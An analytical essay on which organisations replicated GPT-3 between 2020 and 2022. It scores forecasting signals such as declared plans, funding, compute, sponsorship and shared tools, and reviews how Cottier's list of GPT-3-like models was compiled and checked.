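BigScience looks at first like the one exception among the followers, because it declared its aim early and then achieved it. It was an open collaboration of academic, industrial and independent researchers, started by Hugging Face and two French public computing organisations, GENCI and IDRIS. It opened in the spring of 2021 as a year-long research workshop, and one of its stated aims was to train a very large multilingual language model. It finished that model, BLOOM, in July 2022, so anyone following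 the project had more than a year's notice.

Naver, which runs South Korea's largest internet platform, had done the same thing earlier. On 8 October 2020 it announced a supercomputer of more than 700 petaflops (700 × 10¹⁵ operations per second) (Lee, *Naver Builds Supercomputer... Strengthening AI Technology Competitiveness*). It said it would use the machine to develop Korean and Japanese language models that surpassed GPT-3. The following month Naver and the messaging company LINE announced that they would build the Japanese model together.

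HyperCLOVA, the Korean half of the plan, followed on 25 May 2021. Naver said in its announcement that it had been using the technology in its search engine since 6 May, so some version was ready by then. The lead time was slightly under seven months. The Japanese model took longer, and LINE (2021) demonstrated a version still in development at its conference in July 2021.

Other Korean companies made similar promises and did not keep them in full:

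- SK Telecom planned a Korean model with 150 billion parameters by the end of 2021, according to The Asia Business Daily's *SKT Collaborates with National Institute of Korean Language to Develop 'AI Hangukeo'*. The first model to come out of the project, which The Asia Business Daily reported that September, had 1.2 billion.
- KT, another telecoms company, said in September 2021 that it would finish training a very large model by the end of the year and sell it in the first half of 2022, as KED Global's *KT to commercialize hyperscale AI model by H1 2022* (2021) reported. SAMENA Daily News gave the eventual target as more than 200 billion parameters. KT had no known model of that size by September 2022.
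- LG promised the most. In May 2021 LG AI Research, the group's AI laboratory, announced an investment of 100 billion won (close to $100 million) over three years and a model with 600 billion parameters in the second half of the year.

LG did present a model, EXAONE, that December. It had about 300 billion parameters, half the number LG had promised but well above GPT-3's. KED Global's *LG unveils multimodal ‘supergiant AI’ with unprecedented parameters* (2021) described a training set of 600 billion pieces of text and 250 million images. If those pieces of text were tokens, and each passed through the whole network once, the formula gives about 10²⁴ FLOP, three times GPT-3's total. Both assumptions are uncertain, and the article does not establish how good the model was. EXAONE is not on Cottier's list, but it could be a follower he missed.

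### Scoring declared intent

The 12 models came from ten developers, counting Microsoft and NVIDIA as one, because DeepMind built both Gopher and Chinchilla and Google built both LaMDA-PT and PaLM. Two of the ten, Naver and BigScience, had stated their plans publicly, so declared intent has a recall of 20%.

Precision depends heavily on which failed plans an observer includes. EleutherAI certainly belongs in the count, which makes precision 2 out of 3. Including the Korean companies lowers it.

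| What the count includes | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Naver, BigScience and EleutherAI | 2 of 3 (67%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| The same, plus LG, SK Telecom and KT as failures | 2 of 6 (33%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| All six, with LG as a success | 3 of 6 (50%) | 3 of 11 (27%) |
| All six, with LG as a failure and HyperCLOVA not comparable | 1 of 6 (17%) | 1 of 9 (11%) |

Cottier also came to doubt BLOOM's quality, and excluding it has the same effect as excluding HyperCLOVA. Under the strict definition of replication, both scores fall to zero, because Meta is then the only success and it had announced nothing.

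The likelihood ratio is just as unstable. Suppose an observer in 2020 had listed 40 candidates, including all ten followers and all the organisations that declared a plan. With only EleutherAI as a failure, the ratio is

(2/10) ÷ (1/30) = 6

which would make a declaration quite strong evidence. With LG, SK Telecom and KT as further failures, it becomes

(2/10) ÷ (4/30) = 1.5

which is hardly worth having. Korean business papers covered these plans closely and partly in English. Companies in China and elsewhere may have made similar promises that attracted less attention, so even 33% could be too high.

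Recall is low in every version of the count. One probable reason is that the organisations best able to build such a model had the least to gain from announcing their plans. EleutherAI needed volunteers and free chips, and BigScience needed participants and a public grant, so neither could have worked in secret. Naver presented its model as a matter of national "AI sovereignty" and was competing with other Korean companies for attention. DeepMind, Google and Meta already had staff and computers, and by announcing early they would only have told their rivals what they were doing.

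An observer could still learn something from how specific a declaration was. Naver named the computer, its speed and the model it wanted to beat, and the machine began operating that month. SK Telecom and KT gave a model size and a date. Six cases are too few to test this idea properly, and LG also announced a computer but delivered a model half the promised size.

### Money

Cottier was 85% confident that every publicly known GPT-3-like model had come from a company that did machine-learning research and had more than $10 million, or from a collaboration between such a company and a university or state body. Universities, volunteer groups, very small companies and government laboratories had not produced one alone.

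This signal has a recall of about 100%. However, Cottier drew the boundary after seeing who had built the models, so the high recall partly reflects that choice. The $10 million threshold is also less informative than it seems. Cottier found no figure for the capital of Zhipu.AI, the Chinese start-up that sponsored GLM-130B. He inferred that it probably had more than $10 million because it had been able to pay for the training, so the company can't be used as evidence for the rule.

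The start-up AI21 Labs is the most surprising of the followers. It had reportedly raised $34.5 million by the time it announced Jurassic-1-Jumbo, though elsewhere Cottier says it had raised about $10 million when it trained the model. On the lower figure, it barely meets the condition. Either way, it spent a few million dollars, a large part of its funds, on a single model. An observer could have seen from its bank balance that it could afford this, but many start-ups with as much money did not attempt it.

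Wealth is therefore a signal with very low precision, though it helps rule organisations out. Cottier guessed that thousands of companies, and most states, could afford the computing. Far fewer did machine-learning research, but if even 200 companies met both conditions, the ten organisations that matched GPT-3 would give a precision of at most 5%.

Cottier's estimates that a leading laboratory would have needed about $2 million for computing, and a small team about $10 million, came from a model of the total budget:

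budget = Q · p · k · d ÷ u

Here Q is the number of operations in the final training run and p the list price of renting enough chips to perform one operation at full speed. The share of full speed that the team achieves is u. The ratio of all computing, including failures, to the final run is k, and d is the share of the list price that the team actually pays. For a copy of GPT-3 on A100 chips, Q times p comes to about $0.82 million. The rest depends on skill and on access to hardware, as Cottier's examples show:

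| Team | u | k | d | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading laboratory with its own chips | 0.5 | 2 | 0.3 | about $1 million |
| Start-up with some experienced engineers | 0.4 | 4 | 0.35 | about $3 million |
| Small team renting chips for a year | 0.3 | 5 | 0.63 | about $9 million |

The inputs are rough, and Cottier was 70% confident that the conclusions were correct to within a factor of two. The model also leaves out how long each team would need.

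Any limit expressed in dollars soon goes out of date. In March 2022 DeepMind published the paper on Chinchilla, which showed that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. It gives a formula for the loss L, a measure of how badly a model predicts text:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

With GPT-3's 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, L is about 2.00. A model with 15 billion parameters reaches the same loss when trained on about 1.17 trillion tokens, which takes 1.05 × 10²³ FLOP, a third of GPT-3's compute. Cottier estimated the cost of that final run at $0.29 million for a developer with its own chips and $0.96 million for one renting them at full price.

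GPT-NeoX-20B already had more parameters than EleutherAI needed to match GPT-3's loss. By December 2022, Cottier thought EleutherAI could match GPT-3 if it collected enough text. Equal loss does not guarantee equal performance on particular tasks, but the obstacle that had kept volunteers out was shrinking.

Government laboratories also matched GPT-3 eventually. In 2024 NII, Japan's National Institute of Informatics, announced that a research group it led had trained a model with about 172 billion parameters from scratch, a size it described as "GPT-3 level". Cottier's claim covered only the first two years, so this does not contradict it, but it would be a mistake to apply his rule to later systems.

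### Chips and sponsors

Chips say more than money about what an organisation intends, because a large cluster has fewer uses than a large bank balance. Naver's supercomputer shows how much an observer could have worked out in October 2020. At its advertised 700 petaflops, the machine could perform GPT-3's 3.14 × 10²³ operations in

(3.14 × 10²³) ÷ (7 × 10¹⁷) ≈ 450,000 seconds

or just over five days. Real training runs much more slowly than the advertised speed, but even at a fifth of it Naver would have needed less than a month. The company also had total assets of about $13 billion, so the expense was small for it. Together with the stated aim of beating GPT-3, this made Naver a strong candidate seven months in advance.

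Most followers gave no comparable sign. Google, DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta owned large clusters before GPT-3 and used them for many things. A former Google engineer told Cottier it was unclear whether a model like GPT-3 would have been a priority there, and Google did not finish PaLM until about 18 months after GPT-3. A forecaster counting chips would have ranked Google at or near the top and expected it to match GPT-3 much sooner.

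Sponsored computing was important for organisations without their own clusters. Rethink Priorities ranks it second, behind publicity, among the factors that sped up the development of GPT-3-like models. Besides EleutherAI, four of the groups in the first table relied on it to some extent. French state agencies paid for BLOOM's training on a public supercomputer, Zhipu.AI paid for GLM-130B's training, and Peng Cheng Laboratory, which the Chinese government sponsors, supported both ERNIE 3.0 Titan and PanGu-alpha. Three of the five groups produced a GPT-3-like model, so sponsored computing had a precision of 60% and a recall of 30% as a predictor, about as good as declared intent.

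The amount of sponsorship probably explains why BigScience succeeded and EleutherAI did not. The French grant was worth about $3.4 million. EleutherAI's 10²³ FLOP, at the speed it achieved on its chips (38% of the maximum) and Google's list price, would have cost roughly $0.7 million. Cottier's formula also gives an idea of what EleutherAI lacked. The group spent about two-thirds of its computing on the final run, so k was 1.5, and at list prices a GPT-3-sized model would have needed

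$0.82 million × 1.5 ÷ 0.38 ≈ $3.2 million

which is close to what BigScience received. The figure is optimistic, since one of EleutherAI's leading members, Stella Biderman, said the team had probably been lucky to need so few trial runs. A sponsor offering a few million dollars would still have been a much better sign than one offering a few hundred thousand.

Observers often learn of sponsorship too late to use it as a predictive signal. Zhipu.AI offered its support for GLM-130B on 26 April 2022, and training began on 6 May. The Tsinghua team described the arrangement in August, when it announced the model.

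### Experience with GPT-2

Having described a GPT-2-like model was a better signal, and it had been public since 2019. Eight groups had done so by September of that year, and four of them later helped build a GPT-3-like model. Hugging Face led BigScience, AI21 Labs built Jurassic-1-Jumbo, NVIDIA built Megatron-Turing NLG with Microsoft, and Meta (formerly Facebook) built OPT-175B. Leahy co-founded the group that tried to build one and fell short. The other three, the Grover team, Salesforce and the two Brown students, built none of the models on Cottier's list.

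That is a precision of 50% and a recall of 40%, twice the recall of declared intent, and the evidence was available eight months before GPT-3 appeared. Google and Microsoft had also announced language models larger than GPT-2 by early 2020. Including them raises precision to 60% (6 of 10 groups) and recall to 50% (5 of 10 followers). Having people who had helped build GPT-3 may have been an even stronger sign. Several of them left OpenAI to found the AI company Anthropic, and one reader of Cottier's work guessed that Anthropic had matched GPT-3 internally by mid-2021, although Cottier's list includes no such model.

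This pattern is easy to see with hindsight, but nobody is known to have used it as a forecast in 2020. It would have missed DeepMind, Naver, Inspur, Baidu and Tsinghua University. Naver had announced its plan, and most observers would have listed DeepMind and Baidu among the major AI laboratories. Inspur and Tsinghua would have been harder to identify from English-language sources.

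## How publicity, papers and shared code helped GPT-3's followers

OpenAI published a paper describing GPT-3 and its training and offered access through an API, but kept the weights, training code and data to itself. The same choices could help some potential followers more than others, and an observer who knew which organisations they helped most would have had a better idea of who was likely to follow.

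### Publicity

According to the essay *Scaling Hypothesis*, OpenAI released the GPT-3 paper in May 2020 without a blog post or a media campaign, and researchers showed remarkably little interest. At first, searches for GPT-3 ran at 1–2% of the peak they reached in July, when people with early access to the API began posting demonstrations online. The benchmark results had been public for weeks by then, so the demonstrations, rather than the results, apparently made people take notice.

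Rethink Priorities ranks publicity first among the factors that sped up the development of GPT-3-like models, but the size of its effect is harder to determine. Cottier estimates that without OpenAI's papers, another organisation would have needed about six months to discover such a model or its scaling laws. Because this estimate is for the first organisation to do so, it doesn't show how much later DeepMind or Google would have finished its own model.

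The evidence on those two laboratories comes mainly from interviews. Cottier spoke or wrote to about 30 people, about 17 of whom had worked on large language models. His most useful source on DeepMind was Geoffrey Irving, the last-named author of the Gopher paper, who had joined from OpenAI in October 2019. Irving said that DeepMind had started scaling up language models for AI safety research soon after he arrived, and that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". His account supports the view that GPT-3 had some effect, but it also suggests that DeepMind was already working towards such a model before the GPT-3 paper appeared.

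Iulia Turc, the former Google engineer who doubted that a model like GPT-3 would have been a priority there, told Cottier she thought Google clearly had the resources to build one even before OpenAI did. She described Google as very sceptical of using text-generating models even in its internal products, and said it had not released the ones it had mainly because of ethical concerns. If she was right, Google may have understood what such a model could do and still have seen little reason to build one. Publicity would probably do less to persuade a company with those doubts than one that had overlooked the idea.

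In other cases, the timing fits a publicity effect. EleutherAI's founders came together in July 2020, the month publicity peaked. In October, Naver named GPT-3 as the model to beat. But Naver already had a supercomputer by then and had probably been planning to buy it for more than three months, so GPT-3 may have affected how Naver used the machine more than its decision to buy it.

The lack of an immediate reaction to GPT-3 was misleading. In late August 2020, 86 days after the paper appeared, no laboratory was known to have announced a new model of the same general type that was even as large as Turing-NLG, a 17-billion-parameter model that Microsoft had presented in February. An observer might reasonably have concluded that nobody was following, although DeepMind would finish Gopher four months later.

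OpenAI also decided when the publicity could start. Rethink Priorities estimates that the company published the GPT-3 paper about four months later than it could have, partly to delay wide access to a powerful model. DeepMind later held back the Gopher paper by about nine months, partly for the same reason. If the GPT-3 paper could have appeared in January 2020, OpenAI's real lead over DeepMind was about 11 months, although DeepMind needed only seven months to catch up once the paper was out.

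### Why DeepMind was faster than Google

DeepMind took seven months to build a better model than GPT-3, and Google took about 18. Both had the engineers, the data and the chips, so Cottier attributed the difference to how much attention each company gave to scaling up language models, with OpenAI giving it the most, DeepMind somewhat less and Google the least. Google caught up quickly once it took an interest, and by late 2022 it seemed to Cottier to be putting more resources into such models than OpenAI or DeepMind.

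This explanation is plausible but partly circular, because the main evidence that Google was paying less attention is that it took longer. Irving's account is independent evidence in DeepMind's case. Turc's is evidence about Google's priorities, which are not quite the same as its attention. Cottier also allowed that OpenAI and DeepMind might have seen the potential about equally well, and that OpenAI was just more willing to bet on it.

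Microsoft does not fit the theory well. It held the record for the largest language model before GPT-3 and supplied the computers on which OpenAI trained GPT-3, so it almost certainly noticed the result. Yet Microsoft and NVIDIA did not finish Megatron-Turing NLG until about 14 months after the GPT-3 paper. Perhaps Microsoft was in no hurry because its partner already had such a model. If so, an observer would have needed to know about Microsoft's incentives as well as its awareness of GPT-3.

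To use attention as a signal, an observer has to measure it before the follower builds anything. An observer who ranked Google and DeepMind by their publications would have wrongly expected Google to finish first. Google had already announced language models larger than GPT-2, and in June 2020 it presented GShard, a translation model with 600 billion parameters. GShard used only part of its network for each word, so it falls outside Cottier's definition of a GPT-3-like model. DeepMind had published no language model of comparable size.

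Staff moves might have been a better signal. An outsider could have found out about Irving's move from OpenAI to DeepMind when it happened, 14 months before DeepMind finished Gopher. But this is a single case chosen in hindsight, and AI researchers change employers often.

### What the published details were worth

OpenAI's paper included GPT-3's hyperparameters, the settings that developers choose and the model does not learn. One of them, the learning rate, controls how much the weights change at each training step. If it is too high, training becomes unstable. Developers usually find good values by training many smaller models and looking for a pattern, which uses computing power.

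Cottier estimated the saving in two steps. His own first guess was that finding the settings takes 35% of all the computing in a project. A researcher at an industry laboratory put it at about 10%. Cottier gave the researcher's answer three times the weight of his own:

(35% + 3 × 10%) ÷ 4 ≈ 16%

He then halved the result to 8%, because if OpenAI had kept its settings secret, a follower could have started from the published settings of similar models. The 90% confidence interval is 1% to 20%. For a copy of GPT-3 in 2022, the saving is about $440,000.

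That was a small sum for Meta but not for EleutherAI, which copied GPT-3's settings because it could not afford to run its own search for a 20-billion-parameter model. Cottier put the time saved at two weeks in his detailed account and at one month in the Rethink Priorities summary of the same research.

The following estimates cover what OpenAI withheld as well as what it published. The brackets give 90% confidence intervals.

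| Item | Effect on EleutherAI's project | Effect on Meta's project |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperparameters, which OpenAI published | saved two weeks (0 to 6 weeks) or one month (0 to 3 months) | not estimated in time |
| Training code, which OpenAI withheld | cost two months (1 to 6 months) | cost two weeks (1 to 6 weeks) |
| Training data and the code for preparing it, which OpenAI withheld | cost four weeks (1 to 10 weeks) | not estimated |

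Cottier attributed the difference between EleutherAI's two-month delay and Meta's two-week delay to Meta's larger and more experienced staff. But the two projects also differed greatly in length. EleutherAI worked on its code from December 2020 to February 2022, about 14 months, while Meta's project took about 11 weeks. The delay from the missing code was about 14% of EleutherAI's project and 18% of Meta's, so it delayed Meta at least as much in proportion. EleutherAI's volunteers also mostly worked far less than full time, which lengthens any delay measured in calendar months.

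Data was a smaller obstacle than computing because it costs much less. Rethink Priorities estimates that collecting the raw text for GPT-3 cost about $660,000, and that computing for a typical GPT-3-like project costs about 31 times as much. Preparing the text still takes time. EleutherAI needed several days just to remove duplicates from part of its collection, and Cottier guessed from this that the whole job had taken at least ten times as long.

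If OpenAI had published GPT-3's weights, many more people could have used the model and adapted it to particular tasks. Cottier doubted that this would have led to many new models of the same class, because a group training one from scratch still needs the chips and the staff. The weights of similar models became available from May 2022, but by then Google and DeepMind had already built better models without them.

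A good idea helped more than any of these items. The training formula that DeepMind published with Chinchilla cut the computing needed to match GPT-3 by about two-thirds, while the hyperparameters cut it by 8%. For the leading laboratories, the valuable part of OpenAI's paper was the evidence that a very large language model was worth building. They had their own code, and Cottier was 90% confident that publishing training code a year or more after a model first appeared would speed up their next models by no more than a month.

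The technical details therefore mattered most to groups outside the top few laboratories. The amount of detail in the paper gave observers only a slight reason to take those groups more seriously as potential replicators. Even if EleutherAI had not lost three months to the missing code and data, it would still have been short of chips.

### Followers who objected to closed models

OpenAI withheld GPT-3's weights, which gave some groups a reason to build their own model. EleutherAI, Meta and BigScience all stressed the value of wider access for academic and independent researchers. Meta's team wrote that restricted access had limited research into how such models work and how to make them less biased. BigScience complained that only a few industrial laboratories could fully use large language models, and said it was releasing BLOOM to change that.

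Public complaints about closed models might therefore be a signal, but probably a weak one. Many academics made the same complaint but lacked the means to act on it. Of the three organisations, only Meta could have paid for the whole project itself, and its complaint is known from the paper that announced the finished model, which came too late to help predict it. EleutherAI and BigScience had been open about their aims from the start, so an observer would already have counted them as likely replicators.

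Other followers copied OpenAI's release policy. AI21 Labs and Inspur both offered their models through an API. AI21 Labs makes its money by selling access to trained models, so GPT-3 gave it an example of a product as well as a research result.

### Tools and data from other developers

OpenAI could not stop others from publishing substitutes for its private code. Cottier called the result a diffusion cascade, in which the spread of the things needed to build a model makes it easier for the model itself to spread, even if the original developer never releases it. These include software, datasets, smaller models and descriptions of methods.

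The most important tools dealt with a problem of size. A model with 175 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up

175 billion × 2 bytes = 350 gigabytes

An A100 chip holds 80 gigabytes at most, so the weights alone fill more than four chips, and training requires several times more memory than the weights do. Developers have to divide the model among many chips and keep all of them busy. They can do this in three ways:

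- In tensor parallelism, several chips share the calculations within a single layer of the network.
- In pipeline parallelism, different chips hold different layers and pass their results along.
- In data parallelism, several copies of the model each work on a different part of the text.

NVIDIA's Megatron-LM, the code it had released with its own GPT-2-style model, helps developers split training across many chips. In April 2021 a team led by Deepak Narayanan published a paper on how to combine data, tensor and pipeline parallelism across thousands of chips. Microsoft released a second free tool, DeepSpeed. EleutherAI, Meta, AI21 Labs and BigScience all relied heavily on the two tools. Sid Black of EleutherAI had some complaints about both but told Cottier that Megatron-LM was "really fast" and that he was glad to have it.

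The Pile, a large collection of text, gave similar help with data. EleutherAI's volunteers, who fell short of copying GPT-3 themselves, put it together without any funding and published it at the end of 2020. Meta then used part of it to train OPT-175B, its own copy of GPT-3. Cottier thought this might have saved Meta more than a week, but he was unsure because public data sometimes causes more trouble than it saves.

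NVIDIA shared code because it wanted to sell chips, and EleutherAI did so because it wanted outsiders to be able to study large models. OpenAI had no control over either organisation. An observer who looked only at OpenAI's releases would have overestimated how hard GPT-3 was to copy, and the error would have grown during 2021.

### Does using shared tools identify a follower?

Four groups outside Microsoft and NVIDIA are known to have used Megatron-LM or DeepSpeed for a model of this kind, and three of them matched GPT-3. This precision of 75% comes from a biased sample, because Cottier learned which tools the groups used by studying models they had built. Anyone could download the software, and the count omits groups that tried it but never trained a large model. If 200 groups had tried it, the precision would be 1.5%.

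Recall is low as well, since only three of the ten developers are known to have used tools made by others. Suppose, to take an invented number, that 9 of 30 organisations that did not match GPT-3 had also used them. The likelihood ratio would be

(3/10) ÷ (9/30) = 1

and using the tools would say nothing about who was going to succeed.

Meta and AI21 Labs also described their software too late to help a forecast, when they announced their finished models. EleutherAI did develop its code in public, 14 months before it released GPT-NeoX-20B, but it had already announced its goal.

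Shared tools mostly make replication easier for everyone. They therefore belong in a forecast's base rate, as a reason to expect more organisations on any given list to replicate the system, and to do so sooner.

Making such tools may be a better signal than using them. NVIDIA and Microsoft wrote the two most important ones and then built Megatron-Turing NLG together. EleutherAI assembled The Pile and tried to replicate GPT-3. All three published their tool or dataset well before finishing their model, about two years before in NVIDIA's case. An organisation rarely writes software for training enormous models unless it expects to train some. However, three organisations are weak evidence, and this signal would have missed most of the other followers.

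### Skills that are hard to write down

Published papers and code may still leave out something essential. In *The TEA Set* (1974), the British sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to copy the TEA laser, a type of gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in 1970. None of the scientists he interviewed had got one to work from written sources alone. Those who succeeded had all been in touch with someone who had built a working laser.

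Collins attributed this to tacit knowledge, skills that people have but cannot fully put into words. Some of the missing details were simple, such as how short certain electrical leads had to be. The builders of the first lasers did not always know which details mattered, so they could not have listed them all in a paper.

Meta's experience with OPT-175B suggests that training large language models also takes practical skill. The team published its project logbook, and *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) summarises the main problems. Faulty hardware forced at least 35 manual restarts, and the team had to take more than 100 machines out of service. Training also became unstable several times, and the engineers then went back to an earlier saved copy of the model, lowered the learning rate and resumed. GPT-3's published learning rate was a useful starting point, but the engineers still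 had to watch the run and decide when to change it.

Cottier thought a team needed two years of collective experience, including practice in finding faults at that scale. About 40% of the contributors on the teams he studied worked on infrastructure, such as dividing the model among chips and making training efficient.

EleutherAI acquired its skills partly through personal contact, as Collins would have predicted. Stella Biderman told Cottier that the team had talked at length with researchers at DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and elsewhere, and had also learned much from the smaller models it trained first. DeepMind had hired Irving from OpenAI. In both cases the contact came before the model, although nobody can say whether the projects would have failed without it.

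The two students who copied GPT-2 are a counterexample, because they emailed OpenAI and got no reply, yet produced a comparable model by adapting another group's code. They also had enough free computing for repeated attempts. Unlike a laser, software can be copied exactly, so a downloaded program includes many small decisions that its authors never explained. But it doesn't include everything a follower needs, and one researcher told Cottier that each company must design its training around its own, somewhat different hardware.

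A follower with plenty of chips can make up for some missing experience by trial and error, while one with few chips has to find people who already know what to do. Such contacts are therefore probably most informative about small groups, but outsiders can rarely see them. EleutherAI's conversations are known only because Biderman mentioned them afterwards. Cottier does not say whom the Korean and Chinese teams consulted, so it is unclear whether any of those teams matched GPT-3 from papers and code alone.

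## How the GPT-3 record was compiled and checked

Almost all the systematic evidence about who followed GPT-3 comes from one researcher, Cottier. He spent about 500 hours on the project, mostly between April and August 2022, and kept the details in a public spreadsheet. Rethink Priorities describes the work as part of his first major research project on AI governance. Any precision or recall figure for GPT-3's followers depends on the accuracy of his list, and therefore on how he found them and which ones he could have missed.

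### How Cottier built the list

Cottier started from an existing table of machine-learning models compiled by Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. He then worked through five steps:

1. He kept the models in the "language" category whose estimated training compute was above 10²³ FLOP.
2. He checked these by hand and removed the sparsely activated ones, which use only part of their network for each word.
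3. He ranked the remaining models by how much priority to give them.
4. He added models that other people told him about, and asked Connor Leahy of EleutherAI whether he knew of any further attempts to replicate GPT-3.
5. He compared the result with a list of Chinese models that the political scientists Jeffrey Ding and Jenny Xiao had drawn up for a survey they had not yet published.

Beyond that, he did not actively search for more. He ended up with GPT-3 and the 12 similar models.

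Cottier chose nine models for close study: GPT-3, Gopher, Chinchilla, PaLM, Jurassic-1-Jumbo, OPT-175B, BLOOM, and two that fell short, PanGu-alpha and GPT-NeoX-20B. The compute filter would have removed the last two, but he included them because they looked like failed attempts at a GPT-3-like model. Without them, the record would contain almost no failures.

The evidence on the other six followers is much thinner. Cottier searched for information on HyperCLOVA for about half an hour and read Naver's Korean press release through Google Translate. He spent about two hours on GLM-130B. If he found no sign of an early plan for one of these models, that is weaker evidence that none existed than it would be for Gopher.

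At least two models that may belong on the list are missing from it. In June 2022 the Russian company Yandex released YaLM 100B, a GPT-like model with 100 billion parameters that anyone could download. By the usual formula, it would have reached Cottier's threshold with

10²³ ÷ (6 × 100 billion) ≈ 167 billion tokens

of training text, little more than half of what GPT-3 used. Cottier cites Yandex's announcement in his references but does not list the model. If it qualifies, he also overlooked it when he wrote, in the summary for Rethink Priorities, that BLOOM and GLM-130B were the only GPT-3-like models he knew of that were easy to download.

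The other is Amazon's AlexaTM 20B, published in August 2022. Cottier noted that it beat GPT-3 on some benchmarks and might be better overall. Unlike GPT-3, it uses one part of its network to read the input and another to write the output, which may be why he left it out. That is reasonable for a study of one type of model, but a list of companies able to match GPT-3 should probably include Amazon.

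LG's EXAONE could be a third omission. It handled images as well as text, so a filter on the "language" category might have removed it. Adding Yandex, Amazon and LG would raise the number of developers from 10 to 13. If four of the original ten had shown a signal and none of these three had, the signal's recall would drop from 40% to 31%.

### What a cell in the spreadsheet contains

If a cell in the spreadsheet contains a link, the link leads to the figure's source. Otherwise, the reader should assume the figure comes from the main paper or announcement about the model, which is listed in its own column. A black triangle in the corner of a cell marks a note, which often explains how Cottier arrived at the figure or what exactly it means.

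Cottier warns that his sources are not necessarily the most reliable available and that most cells would still be empty when the project ended. An empty cell means only that nobody filled it in, so counting blanks as "no" when scoring a signal would understate its recall.

Cottier's definition of a GPT-3-like model also differs slightly between the spreadsheet and the published study. He requires training compute comparable to GPT-3's or greater in the spreadsheet, but accepts about a third as much in the study. A model trained with 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP would clearly meet the study's definition, but it's doubtful whether it would count as "comparable" in the spreadsheet.

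Most of the numbers are estimates with a 90% interval, meaning that Cottier thought it 90% likely that the true value lay inside it. He usually applied a standard width:

| Quantity | Usual 90% interval |
|---|---|
| Training compute | half to twice the central estimate |
| Cost of the final training run | 0.4 to 2.7 times the central estimate |
| Size of the core team | 50% either way |
| Date the model was finished | one to eight months wide in total |

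Cottier based the range for compute partly on information from Lennart Heim, a researcher at Epoch, who told him that the estimates in Epoch's table were generally right to within a factor of two. Where Cottier had no systematic way to set an interval, he chose one he would have been willing to bet on.

The standard interval widths are convenient but carry little information about any particular model. GPT-3's cost interval, for example, follows the general rule. OPT-175B's cost interval is much narrower, at $1.5 million to $2.3 million, presumably because Meta published more about how it trained the model.

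### Where the figures conflict

The largest conflict concerns HyperCLOVA. The Akronomicon, a public database of large models, gives its training compute as 630 petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work of a machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day, so this equals

630 × 10¹⁵ × 86,400 ≈ 5.4 × 10²² FLOP

Cottier checked the Akronomicon's figure for GPT-3 and found that it agreed with other sources. But the Akronomicon cites no source for its HyperCLOVA figure, and two other methods give estimates more than ten times as high. One uses the model's size and training text and gives 6.9 × 10²³ FLOP. The other scales up from the hardware and training time of a smaller version and gives about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, although Cottier did not verify that calculation himself.

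The smaller version provides another reason to doubt the low figure. It had 82 billion parameters, and Naver's researchers trained it on 150 billion tokens, which takes

6 × 82 billion × 150 billion ≈ 7.4 × 10²² FLOP

If the Akronomicon were right, Naver would have used less compute to train its largest model, announced in May 2021, than to train one well under half the size. That is possible if the larger model was only partly trained, but the higher figures seem more likely.

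Cottier chose a cautious estimate of about 5 × 10²³. His standard interval around it, 2.5 × 10²³ to 10²⁴, excludes the Akronomicon's number. The threshold of 10²³ lies between the two estimates, so the choice of estimate determines whether Naver counts as a follower. Naver was one of the few companies to declare its intentions.

Cottier's study gives two compute figures for GPT-NeoX-20B, 9.3 × 10²² and 5.0 × 10²² FLOP. The lower figure is the same as his estimate for PanGu-alpha, so it may be a copying error. He also put EleutherAI's whole computing budget at about 10²³ FLOP and the final run's share at two-thirds, which implies a figure between the two, about 6.7 × 10²². All three figures fall below the threshold, so the discrepancy does not change EleutherAI's classification. In one place, Cottier describes 9.3 × 10²² as roughly three times GPT-3's compute, when it is a little under a third.

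Simple checks caught some other mistakes. Tsinghua University announced that the weights of GLM-130B were publicly available, but when Cottier followed the link in October 2022, he found an application form. Rethink Priorities still mentions the need for approval in one part of its summary and describes the model as open to everyone in another. Cottier also noticed that Epoch's table dated GPT-3 to 28 April 2020 instead of 28 May. He later corrected one of his own tables after a reader found that it dated OPT-175B to May 2020, two years too early.

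The one-month error in GPT-3's date hardly affects a chart of computing trends over a decade. It would matter more in a study of the organisations that followed OpenAI, since DeepMind finished Gopher only seven months after the GPT-3 paper appeared.

### What the interviews added

Some motives are known only because Cottier or Shevlane asked about them. Geoffrey Irving told Cottier that DeepMind had kept Gopher's weights, code and data private to limit the spread of things that could do harm without further alignment work. Cottier guessed that DeepMind had delayed the paper for the same reason, but Irving's explanation did not cover the delay. Leahy told Shevlane in an interview why CoreWeave gave EleutherAI free chips.

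Cottier also used interviews to check one person's account against another's. Sid Black said he had done most of the work on GPT-NeoX-20B, and Stella Biderman confirmed it. Opinions about what might have happened were less stable. Black first said the team could "probably" have replicated GPT-3 with more chips. After reading a draft in which Cottier doubted this, Black put the chance that the team had the necessary talent at 40–50%.

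People were also explaining decisions made up to two years earlier, and they already knew how well large language models had turned out. For example, when Irving said that GPT-3 gave DeepMind an organisational push, he might have meant rumours before publication, the paper itself, the later publicity, or a mixture of these, as Cottier acknowledged. A planning document from early 2020 would settle the matter, but none is public.

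Cottier nevertheless tried to estimate how much GPT-3 had sped up the work at DeepMind and Google. He began by asking when a model using that much compute would have appeared if OpenAI had not built one. He combined three answers:

| Method | Expected delay after May 2020 | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the average trend in training compute | 25 months | 30% |
| Extending the upper edge of the trend | 2 months | 50% |
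| The opinion of one researcher who had trained language models | 12 months | 20% |

(0.3 × 25) + (0.5 × 2) + (0.2 × 12) ≈ 11 months

He then reduced the 11 months to six, partly because Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, had told him that GPT-3 was impressive engineering but not a surprise. His 90% interval was 1 to 18 months.

The calculation is sensitive to choices that are hard to justify. The 25 months is a weighted average of five trend-line estimates, which range from 9 to 75 months. Leaving out the 75-month estimate lowers the overall result from 11 months to about 9. Cottier used the same six months as his estimate of how soon another organisation would have discovered such a model without OpenAI's papers. He said he knew very little about DeepMind's or Google's plans.

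### How OPT-175B passed the test

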